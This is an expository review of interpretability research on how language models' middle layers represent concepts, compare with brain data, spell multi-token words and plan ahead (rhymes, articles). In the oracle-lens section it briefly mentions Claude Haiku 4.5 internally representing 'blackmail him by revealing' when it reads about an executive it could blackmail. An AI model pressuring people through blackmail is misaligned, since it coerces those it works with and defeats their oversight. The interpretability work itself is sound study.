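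Researchers studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, all with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries. For each layer, they took the vector at the end of each of 10,000 20-word passages and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting set. It was never more than a tiny fraction of 4,096. In four of the models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller, rise near the end, which the researchers did not analyse.

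When they shuffled the words of the source texts, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Shuffling keeps the same words, so a peak that only reflected their variety should have remained. Untrained models also had no peak, and in Pythia, whose training checkpoints are public, the peak grew during training. The peak therefore depends on both what the model has learned and some structure in the text.

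Cheng and colleagues then checked how much the peak layers still have in common with the input. For each passage, they found its nearest neighbour at one layer, A, and looked up how that neighbour ranks by distance at another layer, B. With N passages, their measure is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank at B

A Δ near 0 means that neighbours at A are also neighbours at B, and a Δ near 1 means that they are no closer at B than chance. Δ was high from the peak layers to the first layer, so most passages that were neighbours at the peak were not neighbours at the input. Δ was low between the peak layers of different models, so models from different developers group passages in similar ways at this depth.

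Probes showed that the content of the representations also changed around the peak. Probes for surface properties, such as sentence length and whether a sentence contains a particular word, became less accurate through the peak. Probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, makes sense and describes two events in a plausible order reached roughly their best accuracy within the peak and remained about as accurate in later layers. In OPT, both the peak and these changes came late, so their alignment is less likely to be a coincidence. After the peak, probes could again detect particular words more easily, perhaps because the model was preparing its output.

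These results are good evidence that the middle layers move away from the surface of the input. They are weaker evidence about the next token, since Δ from each layer to the last had no clear relation to the peak. An earlier peak was correlated with better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and the prediction error), but the 15 data points came from only five models. Intrinsic dimension also counts the ways vectors vary without identifying them. Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the high dimension has a function, for example by removing layers or restricting their dimension.

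### Comparisons with the brain

Two later studies tested whether the layers at the peak also resemble the human brain more than other layers do, and whether next-token prediction could explain the resemblance. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) used brain scans of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. For every layer of four language models, Cheng and Antonello fitted a linear map from the layer's vectors to the activity at each small spot in the brain, and tested it on new stories. Across layers, the accuracy of these maps correlated with intrinsic dimension at an average of 0.85 to 0.96, depending on the model.

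They also used the tuned lens to measure how well each layer's vectors predict the next token. In OPT-1.3b, the match with the brain was best at layer 17, and from there on the error in next-token prediction fell steeply. They interpret this as a shift from building a representation of the text to predicting what comes next. In Pythia the shift was more gradual.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) extended the comparison to six language models and three speech models, and added recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people. Across the layers of all nine models, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrodes. In the language models, the layer that best predicted brain activity was 40–70% of the way through the network, whereas the last layer was always best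 at predicting the next token. In a statistical model that included both dimension and next-token error, only dimension was related to accuracy on the scans. For the electrodes, both were related to accuracy, but the effect of dimension was about four times as large.

This is a reasonable argument against the idea that models resemble brains because both predict the next word, but it is weak evidence about how either works. The layers of a network form a smooth sequence, so any two quantities that rise towards the middle and then fall will be highly correlated, whatever causes them. The linear map, like a probe, also can't show that the model uses the information the map extracts. Cheng and Antonello acknowledge that it is hard to infer the brain's mechanisms from similarity alone, and the same is true of the model's.

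One control shows that high dimension alone does not produce the match with the brain. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello gave the words of the podcasts random features that encoded nothing about language, and raised the intrinsic dimension of those features. Beyond a dimension of about 150, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity levelled off near 0.04, while layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 at lower dimensions. In another experiment, they trained a speech model directly on brain scans, and its match with the brain, its intrinsic dimension and the accuracy of probes for meaning all increased. This result does not identify any step in a language model's computation.

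### Flower, between fleur and 花

Translation makes it easier to separate meaning from tokens, because the input and the output use different words for the same thing. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth, "fleur", without one. The correct next token is 花, the Chinese word for "flower".

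The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. At the last position of each prompt, they used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent through the layers. They also measured how closely the vector h lines up with the model's output vectors u:

E² = average of cos²(h, uₛ) / average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ)

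The averages run over all tokens s and t. They call E the token energy. Any part of h at right angles to all the output vectors has no direct effect on the scores, but later layers can still use it. In the largest model, with 80 layers, they found three phases:

| Layers | Spread of the predictions (15 bits = all tokens equally likely) | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
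| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

When Llama-2 translates "fleur" into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues think its middle layers represent a concept that is not a word in any language. In their view, this concept lies closer to "flower" than to 花 because most of the training text was English, which can make the model appear to translate into English first. They point to the low token energy in the middle phase, which leaves most of the vector free for information that doesn't immediately affect the next token.

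The low token energy is compatible with both explanations. A vector that contains the English word could still consist mostly of other information, such as the context and the language of the answer. The energy was equally low in the first 40 layers, where the logit lens showed no concept. The lens can also only output tokens, so even a perfectly neutral concept would show up as a word in some language.

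The detour through English was less clear when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, which became probable at the same time as the English word or sooner. In German, French and Russian, the English word still came first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer may explain the difference, since all the Chinese words were single tokens and most of the Russian and German words were not. To find out whether the model uses the English-like content, researchers have to change it and see whether the Chinese answer changes too.

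### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports making such changes with the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, this lens first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the intermediate vector.

Suppose that someone adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers, where attention can carry it to later positions. At the last layer, the vector at a position t′, which is either t or a later position, changes by approximately

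(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the final vector changes in response to each entry of the earlier one. It differs from text to text. The researchers averaged it over all pairs of positions t and t′ in 1,000 texts, which gives one fixed matrix J_ℓ for each layer. The lens then computes

scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h)

where W is the output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling before the output. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing. If u is the output vector of a token, its score is, apart from the rescaling, the inner product of h with

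v = J_ℓᵀu

so each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction v at every layer.

Averaging over many texts makes the lens useful for finding intermediate steps, because it keeps a direction's general effect and largely removes the effect of the particular question. For example, in a text that asks how many legs a spider has, adding the "spider" direction may raise the score of "8". In most other texts it won't, but it will make the model more likely to mention spiders at some point. The tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, so it tends to reveal the answer early but miss the steps before it.

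In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. They applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". Across a range of middle layers, the highest-ranked token was "orange", and in the last layers it was "edly", the next fragment. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at the same place, followed by "seven" in later layers. These words were in neither the prompt nor the output and had nothing to do with either fragment, so a blend of the current and next tokens can't account for them.

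### Where the readable content begins and ends

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues divide the network into three bands. They number the layers from 0 to 100, so that a layer's number is its depth as a percentage:

| Band | Layers | Highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early ("sensory") | up to about 38 | mostly noise |
| Middle ("workspace") | about 38–92 | concepts that often persist over several positions |
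| Late ("motor") | from about 92 | the next token |

Several measurements change at about the same depths. At the start of the middle band, the scores become concentrated on a few tokens, and the top token begins to stay the same from one position to the next. At the end of the band, the top token changes more often between positions and increasingly matches the model's actual prediction. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, so each boundary is accurate to about four percentage points at best. They note that the sampling also makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

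The early band could be empty only because the lens fails there. An average Jacobian may be a poor guide when so many layers still lie ahead. To look for a boundary without the lens, the researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

Researchers put a blend of the vectors for two countries into sentences such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit the country, and raised the blend's weight α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the resulting vector moved gradually from country B to country A as α rose. From about layer 38, it stayed close to country B and then switched abruptly to country A. So something changes at this depth, although the experiment doesn't rule out that earlier layers contain concepts in a form the lens can't detect.

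The boundaries also depend on the method, although the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and measurements of intrinsic dimension all show that the middle of the network is different. In the largest Llama-2 model that Wendler and colleagues studied, the logit lens showed English words only from halfway through the network. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied both lenses to the same prompt, the logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, where the Jacobian lens already showed relevant words, so the logit lens may account for some of the late start in Llama-2. The peak in intrinsic dimension begins only about a fifth of the way through most of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied.

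### Swapping a spider for an ant

To answer "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced it with "ant" and left everything else in the vector unchanged. They first wrote the vector as

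h = a·v_spider + b·v_ant + rest

and then exchanged the two coefficients:

h′ = b·v_spider + a·v_ant + rest

When they did this at every position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, each time replacing the intermediate with another member of the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fits the replacement in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

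The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6", in which case the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To test this, the researchers compared it with a direct swap of the two answers at different depths. If swapping the intermediates worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percentage points of depth.

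Another worry is that the lens is built from effects on the output, so its directions are bound to influence what the model writes. To test whether these directions are special, the researchers found the intermediates without using the lens. They averaged the model's vectors over prompts that imply the same intermediate but ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split each resulting vector into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values. The remainder therefore seems to work mostly by causing later layers to write the intermediate into the lens directions.

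A similar swap bears on the question Wendler and colleagues left open. When the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answers 大 ("big"), and the lens shows "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced these with "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). The model therefore uses content that the lens labels in English to produce an answer in Chinese. The lens also showed the word "Chinese", which suggests that the model represents the answer's language separately. But the experiment doesn't prove that the content is English. The label is the token that the direction promotes most on average, and in mostly English text that would be an English word even if the direction represented a language-neutral concept.

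If the middle layers hold a concept in a general form, the same swap should work for different questions. The researchers swapped the concept "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. In most of the failures, the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

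The network's weights also make it more sensitive to these directions. In the middle band, the next layer's MLP responds about ten times as strongly to a lens direction as to a random one, while in the early layers it responds about equally to both. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues liken the whole arrangement to the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences, and they note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops the theory relies on.

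Much of the computation does not use the lens directions. After the model processed a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the information that keeps the text in Spanish must be elsewhere in the vectors. At any one position and layer, about 25 lens directions are active, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance. The lens therefore finds only part of what the middle layers hold, though that part matters for certain tasks.

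The lens also outputs only a list of words. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", the list doesn't show that the legs belong to the spider. The researchers consider it plausible that the model binds such concepts in a way the lens can't detect. Their swaps are therefore much better evidence for objects in the middle layers than for composites. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public, though the team has released its code and a version of the lens for open models.

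### Concepts without a token of their own

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can show only a piece of a word or name that spans several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Adding directions for these longer words and names is not simple, because the probability of the whole depends on its first tokens, and the model would have to produce those before anyone could compute the effect on the rest.

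Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried a way around this that they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had a Claude model write passages that end just before the word would naturally occur. With μ_w for the average vector at the end of the passages for word w, μ for the average over all words and Σ for the covariance of the vectors, the direction for w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

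where λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. This direction separates contexts in which the model is about to write w from other contexts. A result from statistics, Stein's lemma, connects it to the Jacobian lens. If x has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for any smooth function g

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

Let g(x) be the probability that w comes next. The left side is the average effect of a small change in x on that probability, which is close to what the Jacobian lens measures. The right side gives the most weight to vectors that precede w, so it points in the direction of Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ). Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the match is approximate.

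In a prompt about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German. The same swap with the Jacobian lens, using its directions for the first token of each name, did not. Over 112 swaps, the template lens worked about equally well regardless of word length, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on multi-token words. However, the template lens requires a few hundred runs of the model for every word. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes shows the final answer too early, probably because it too relies on correlation with the output.

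A further extension, the oracle lens, produces whole phrases. A second model learns to propose phrases whose template-like directions, added together, come as close as possible to the original vector. In Haiku 4.5, these sums accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that evens out the directions. When Haiku 4.5 read about an executive it could blackmail, one of the phrases was "blackmail him by revealing", which expresses a relation between its parts that a list of single words can't. However, the second model can produce fluent English and may add some of this structure itself, so researchers would still have to show that the original network represents the relation.

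### When a model skips the intermediate step

The spider question has two hops, one from the description to the animal and one from the animal to the number of legs. The model has to compute y = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the intermediate object. Models still often fail at such questions even when they can answer both parts separately, a weakness known as the compositionality gap.

When they succeed, they don't always compute the intermediate object. On some questions it appears in the residual stream on the way to the answer. On others there is no detectable sign of it, and the model seems to go straight from x to y. Which of these happens is strongly related to the geometry of the embeddings. The direct route dominates when roughly the same shift b leads from the starting object to the answer in every case:

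y ≈ x + b

To name the language spoken in the country whose capital is Tokyo, a model can go from Tokyo to Japan and then from Japan to Japanese. If the step from "Tokyo" to "Japanese" is nearly the same as the step from "Paris" to "French", the model can instead treat the two hops as a single relation and skip the country. Otherwise, it is more likely to go through the country. This is a correlation, and an intermediate can also be present in a form that the researchers' tools don't detect.

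Skipped steps could explain some of the failed swaps in Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, since replacing an object that the model doesn't use would leave the answer unchanged. The researchers suggest another cause: the model's representation of a concept may not match the direction the lens assigns to it. A missing vocabulary entry can't be the cause in their main test, because all 50 intermediates were single tokens. With either of the other two causes, the lens would show the intermediate only weakly, so telling them apart would require another way to find the intermediate, such as the averages over prompts that the researchers used to check the lens.

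## How an abstraction is written out as tokens

To write "northeastern", a language model has to produce the word in the pieces its tokenizer uses. Llama-2-7b must pick "n", then "ort", "he" and "astern", running the network once for each. Picking "n" takes knowledge of how the tokenizer splits this word, which has nothing to do with compass directions.

Once the model has written "n", the position of "n" starts with only that token's embedding, and any other information has to come through attention. Attention in each layer reads the previous layer's output, so if layer 20 produces the representation of the word at the preceding position, the position of "n" can't use it before layer 21.

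There are three ways the model could finish the word:

- It could hold the word. A representation of "northeastern" forms before the first token, and each position passes it on to the next until the word is complete.
- It could recompute. The model picks only "n" and works out each later token from the text so far, including the pieces it has just written.
- It could look back. The representation stays where it formed, and attention reads it from there at every step.

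A model may well mix them. Few English words are still possible after "n|ort|he", so it could predict the ending from the text alone, even if it couldn't predict the middle that way. The late neurons described in *Softmax Linear Units*, such as the one that promotes "rag" after "st", are compatible with all three.

One test for recomputing is to change what the network represents just before the word, keep the first token the same, and see whether the second token changes. If the model works only from the text, the second token shouldn't change.

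### How much one vector reveals about later tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how well a single vector predicts tokens beyond the next one. It used vectors from GPT-J at 1,000 places in ordinary text where the model had predicted the next token correctly. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the question is whether "York" can already be predicted from the vector at "in".

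The researchers tried several ways to read later tokens from the vector. They trained two linear maps on 100,000 tokens, one to predict token scores directly and the other to predict the final-layer vector at the later position. The other methods transplanted the vector into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, and let GPT-J continue from there. The most successful version replaced the text prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out later tokens.

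With the trained prompt, GPT-J's token after next matched the one in its original continuation in over 48% of cases. A table that lists the most common next token for each token matched in 20.1%. This comparison is sensible because the transplanted run also received the real next token. For example, it had to produce "York" after being given "New". For tokens further ahead, the run received two or three real tokens, so a fair baseline would need to use them all.

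The linear maps were used without this help. In layer 14, where the trained prompt worked best, they were right only about 25% of the time. A linear map therefore can't read most of what the vector reveals about "York", and the remaining layers have to compute it. This is what we would expect if the vector identified the city without spelling its name. The depth also fits this explanation, since later tokens were easiest to read in the middle of the network, while the next token was easiest to read in the last layer.

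On names of several tokens, the lens scored 44%, 42% and 37% for the three tokens after the next one, which is similar to its performance elsewhere or slightly worse. This counts against the idea that the lens is reading whole objects, because it should then do best on such names. Accuracy depended much more on how predictable the text was, rising from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. The vector may therefore contain general information about how the text will continue, of which a half-finished name is only one example. The figures are probably higher than they would be for text in general, because the researchers chose places where GPT-J was already right about the next token.

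### Copying by token and copying by word

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the test described above. It studied how models copy text that has already appeared. The known mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and promotes the token that came after it. Induction heads copy one token at a time, but the researchers looked for heads that copy whole words.

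Their prompts contain a sequence of random tokens followed by a name or word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into w|ax|wing. The random tokens then appear again, followed by "w". The model can see that the text is repeating, so it predicts "ax". In a second version, different random tokens replace the whole first half, including "waxwing", and nothing in the text points to "ax" any more. The researchers then took the output of one attention head in the first version, at the position just before the final "w", and inserted it into the second. Each head gets a score:

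score = average over all names of [P(second token, with the head's output inserted) − P(second token, without it)]

Both versions end in the same "w", so if "ax" becomes more likely, the model must be using something the head wrote one position earlier, before the word began.

Some heads raised the probability of the second token in all four models the researchers tested (each with 7 or 8 billion parameters). When the researchers replaced the names with random tokens, the largest effects were at least three times smaller, so these heads are not just copying several tokens at once. This is good evidence that models don't rely entirely on recomputing, at least when they copy. It doesn't distinguish holding from looking back, because for the second token, the preceding position is also where the word formed. A test on the third token could distinguish them.

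The researchers call these concept induction heads, and they found little overlap with the heads that copy single random tokens. The two kinds also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane" (window|p|ane), the token-copying heads attend to "window" in the earlier copy, while the concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the early layers have assembled a representation of the whole word.

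To find out what each kind of head is for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which was either a copy or a translation or some other transformation of the first. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages from unrelated text. In Llama-2-7b, this had the following effects:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
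|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | little effect | fails |
| Copy English words | little effect | little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | accuracy falls | little effect |

The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by token or by meaning. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but less clear in Pythia-6.9b when the token heads were missing. The separation was weaker for single-token words.

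After researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. "Comments to his lines" became "comments on his lines", and the clauses changed places. Llama-3-8b, asked to repeat a Python loop, rewrote it in a more compact, valid form. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people can grasp a written word's meaning but not its spelling. One such patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

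Translation is the most revealing case, because the output shares no spelling with the input. The researchers ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translates a word from Spanish to Italian and saved the outputs of the top concept heads at the last position. They then inserted these outputs into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. With 80 heads, the model tended to translate the word from the Spanish prompt into Chinese. For example, if the Spanish word meant "child", it would write the Chinese word for "child".

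These heads can't be passing on a list of Italian tokens, since the model would then write Italian. Another set of heads, which earlier work had linked to recognising the task, affected the language of the answer but not its meaning. When their outputs from a French–English prompt were inserted into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. The word's meaning and the language of the answer therefore arrive separately, and the network then combines them into a spelling.

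In the translation experiment, the researchers inserted the saved outputs again at every new token, so the model had a fresh copy of the meaning available for each piece of the Chinese word. The experiment therefore doesn't show that inserting the meaning once is enough. To find out whether the model needs it again after the first piece, they would have to stop inserting the outputs once that piece is written.

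### An output entry for a whole word

If the network computes which word to write before writing it, one inner product might be enough to select the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding multi-token words to Llama-2-7b's vocabulary, as both inputs and outputs.

For each new word, they used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which the vector at the word's last token identifies the word. With r for that vector, they then applied two linear maps, one into the space of the input embeddings and one into the space of the output vectors:

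ê = T_E r and û = T_U r

They fitted both maps using only tokens the model already had. Finally, they adjusted all the new entries together:

e = ê + W_E ê and u = û + W_U û

Kaplan and colleagues kept the layers and the existing vocabulary frozen. They describe the method as free of fine-tuning, which is somewhat generous, because they trained two matrices, W_E and W_U, on up to 20 million tokens. With vectors of 4,096 entries, these matrices together contain about 34 million numbers.

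The table gives the accuracy at places where the next word is one of the new ones:

| | English Wikipedia | Biomedical abstracts | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first token of the word | 32.2% | 28.0% | 41.3% |
| Expanded model, whole word | 17.1% | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| Expanded model, whole word or its old first token | 28.4% | 25.9% | 41.4% |
| Expanded model with averaged token vectors, whole word | 7.1% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

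The tasks in the first two rows differ in difficulty because many words can share a first token. Even so, the model picked the whole word in Arabic almost as often as the original model picked the first token. In English, it still often chose the old first token. Accuracy across all tokens fell by less than one percentage point.

A trained matrix of this size could in principle fit the output vectors of a few thousand words one by one, without any help from r. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the model did much worse when the same procedure and training started from the average of each word's token vectors (last row of the table).

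So the vector just before a word often contains enough information to distinguish the whole word from others, even after the last layer, where the model normally has to predict only the word's first token. The output vector for the word is also close to a linear function of the vector that represents the word when the model reads it. We would expect this if the model used the same code to read and write words. But the original model has no output entry for "northeastern", and the experiment does not show that the model uses the information that distinguishes the whole word to predict "ort" after "n".

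### Preparing for later tokens

A vector can contain information about later tokens for two reasons. The network may compute something at one position only because it will be useful at a later one, which *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls pre-caching. Or the information may help predict the next token and also happen to be useful later, which the paper calls breadcrumbs. To separate the two, the study compares ordinary models with models trained myopically, meaning that errors at later positions don't affect what the network learns to compute at earlier ones. Myopic training can produce breadcrumbs but doesn't reward pre-caching, so how much worse the myopic models perform measures how much ordinary models gain from pre-caching.

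The gap was small for small models like GPT-2, which points to breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models. The study also used an artificial task that is impossible without pre-caching to show that a transformer can learn to do it, but pre-caching seems to help small models little on ordinary text.

How much information a model computes about later tokens also depends on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the computation that precedes each output into a short code and measured how much information the code contained about later tokens. In text from an artificial grammar, that information decreased steadily with distance and mostly concerned the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, where a good first step depends on the destination, the code contained comparatively much more information about tokens further ahead.

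Neither result is specifically about spelling. Breadcrumbs would be enough to spell a word, because anything that identifies "northeastern" helps the model pick "n" and can then help it pick "ort".

### Choosing a word before its turn

To write "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" because of a word it hasn't written yet. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses cases like this to define planning by two conditions. A representation in the model must cause it to write a particular word later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write earlier text that makes the word fit (backward planning). A representation of "Austin" at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets only the first condition, since the model doesn't need to know the capital to write "is". By this definition, spelling could be a very short plan, if a representation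 of "northeastern" leads the model to write both "n" and, three tokens later, "astern".

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked which article came next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. The researchers used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what an MLP computes, and found features for "accountant" that were active at "is". Switching off such features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" more likely.

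The "accountant" feature seems to work largely through other features that promote the right article, rather than by promoting "an" directly. Changing it had a much weaker effect when all the other features were frozen. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but a similar explanation is harder to believe for another task the models could do, choosing between "is" and "are" before the answer to a small subtraction problem. In a Spanish version, which the models did less well, the features for the upcoming noun responded to the English word for it. As in Feucht and colleagues' translations, the network seems to represent the word separately from its spelling in the output language.

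Models can plan further ahead when they write rhymes. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words before it, from a comparison with a starving animal to a description of a powerful habit. In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

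In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's vectors over first lines with one rhyme, such as "pain", and over first lines with another, such as "sick". They then added the difference, multiplied by 1.5, at a single position near the end of a new first line. In nearly all models, the second line took the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. To check whether the earlier words of the second line had changed to suit the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model fill in the ending. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words did lead towards the rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

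This result leaves open whether the model computes any of the ending in advance. In most models, the change worked only at the last word of the first line, which the ending has to rhyme with. Making the vector for "sick" more like the vector for "pain" is much like changing the word in the poem. A model that computes the rhyme from the first line only when it reaches the ending would respond the same way.

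Evidence from inside the models suggests that this is mostly what happens. Hanna and Ameisen traced how the rhyme reaches the second line in Qwen-3. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause attention to return to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound are active. Attention copies these features forward once, and they stay active for the last few tokens, until the model outputs the rhyme. In Gemma2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second, though they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually late in the line. In four couplets, replacing the outputs of just these two heads reproduced 59–93% of the effect of steering.

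Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it, and found little evidence that they do. They steered Qwen-3 towards a new rhyme and saved the second line it wrote. They then had the model complete either this line or its original one, still steering it towards the new rhyme, and it produced that rhyme equally often in both cases. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' result, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which supplies the new rhyme whatever the words in between, so their test could easily miss a small contribution from those words. In a small minority of couplets, they found features for a specific word, such as "night", that became active shortly before a phrase like "in the night". In the larger Qwen-3 models, planning therefore seems to cover short phrases rather than whole lines.

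A third study, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), compared what probes can read at the line break with what the model uses from there. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average. In the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the positions after it. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models gather information about the rhyme at the line break.

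Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect at any layer, whereas replacing the vector at the last word changed the rhyme at every layer. Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. Its rhyme depended on the last word up to about layer 30 and on the line break after that. Replacing the vector at the line break produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of poems). Changing only what five attention heads carry from the last word to the line break produced it in 57%.

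These results suggest that being able to read future text from a model's vectors doesn't show that the model planned it. Pochinkov (2025) used Patchscopes to try to read a paragraph's topic from the vectors just before the paragraph begins, and treated success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although counting takes no plan. Ma and Rui's experiment gives a real example, since Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B gather the rhyme at the line break but don't use it from there. The earlier text may largely determine a paragraph's topic too, and the model could work it out again at every position.

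### Spelling out "northeastern"

Suppose that Llama-2-7b is translating a list of words into English and the next answer is "northeastern". Much of the evidence comes from this model and this kind of task, so the example shows the account at its strongest:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Concept heads at the position before the answer bring in the word's meaning | Shown by removing the heads and by swapping their outputs |
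| Other heads bring in the language of the answer | Shown by swapping their outputs |
| Later layers combine the two and promote "n" | The outcome is certain, the mechanism is conjecture |
| The position of "n" gets the word through attention and promotes "ort" | Shown for the second token of a copied name, conjecture for translation |
| The positions of "ort" and "he" promote "he" and "astern" | Conjecture |
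| At "astern", the model registers that the word is complete and moves on | Joining the pieces is shown, its role in ending the word is conjecture |

The least understood step is the choice of "n". No rule connects the northeast to this token, so the network must have learned a separate fact for every word it can write, much as it has to learn which sport an athlete plays. Late MLPs could plausibly store these facts. The late neurons in *Softmax Linear Units* might store some of them, but those neurons respond to a piece of a word that the model has already written, so they don't explain how it chooses the first piece. In Claude models, the Jacobian lens mostly shows the next token in the last few layers, which is consistent with a late conversion but doesn't show how the conversion works.

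When the model writes the later pieces of a word, it can use information only in layers above the one where that information becomes available. In *Future Lens*, tokens beyond the next one were easiest to read in the middle layers. If the rest of "northeastern" also becomes available at the position of "n" in the middle layers, the model can use it only in the layers above. The lower layers at "n" have only the text so far, so they may start to compute a continuation again before the word is available. "North", "northern" and "northeastern" all remain possible after the first letter, but each further piece rules out candidates, and by "astern" the text so far and the information from the middle layers should almost always agree.

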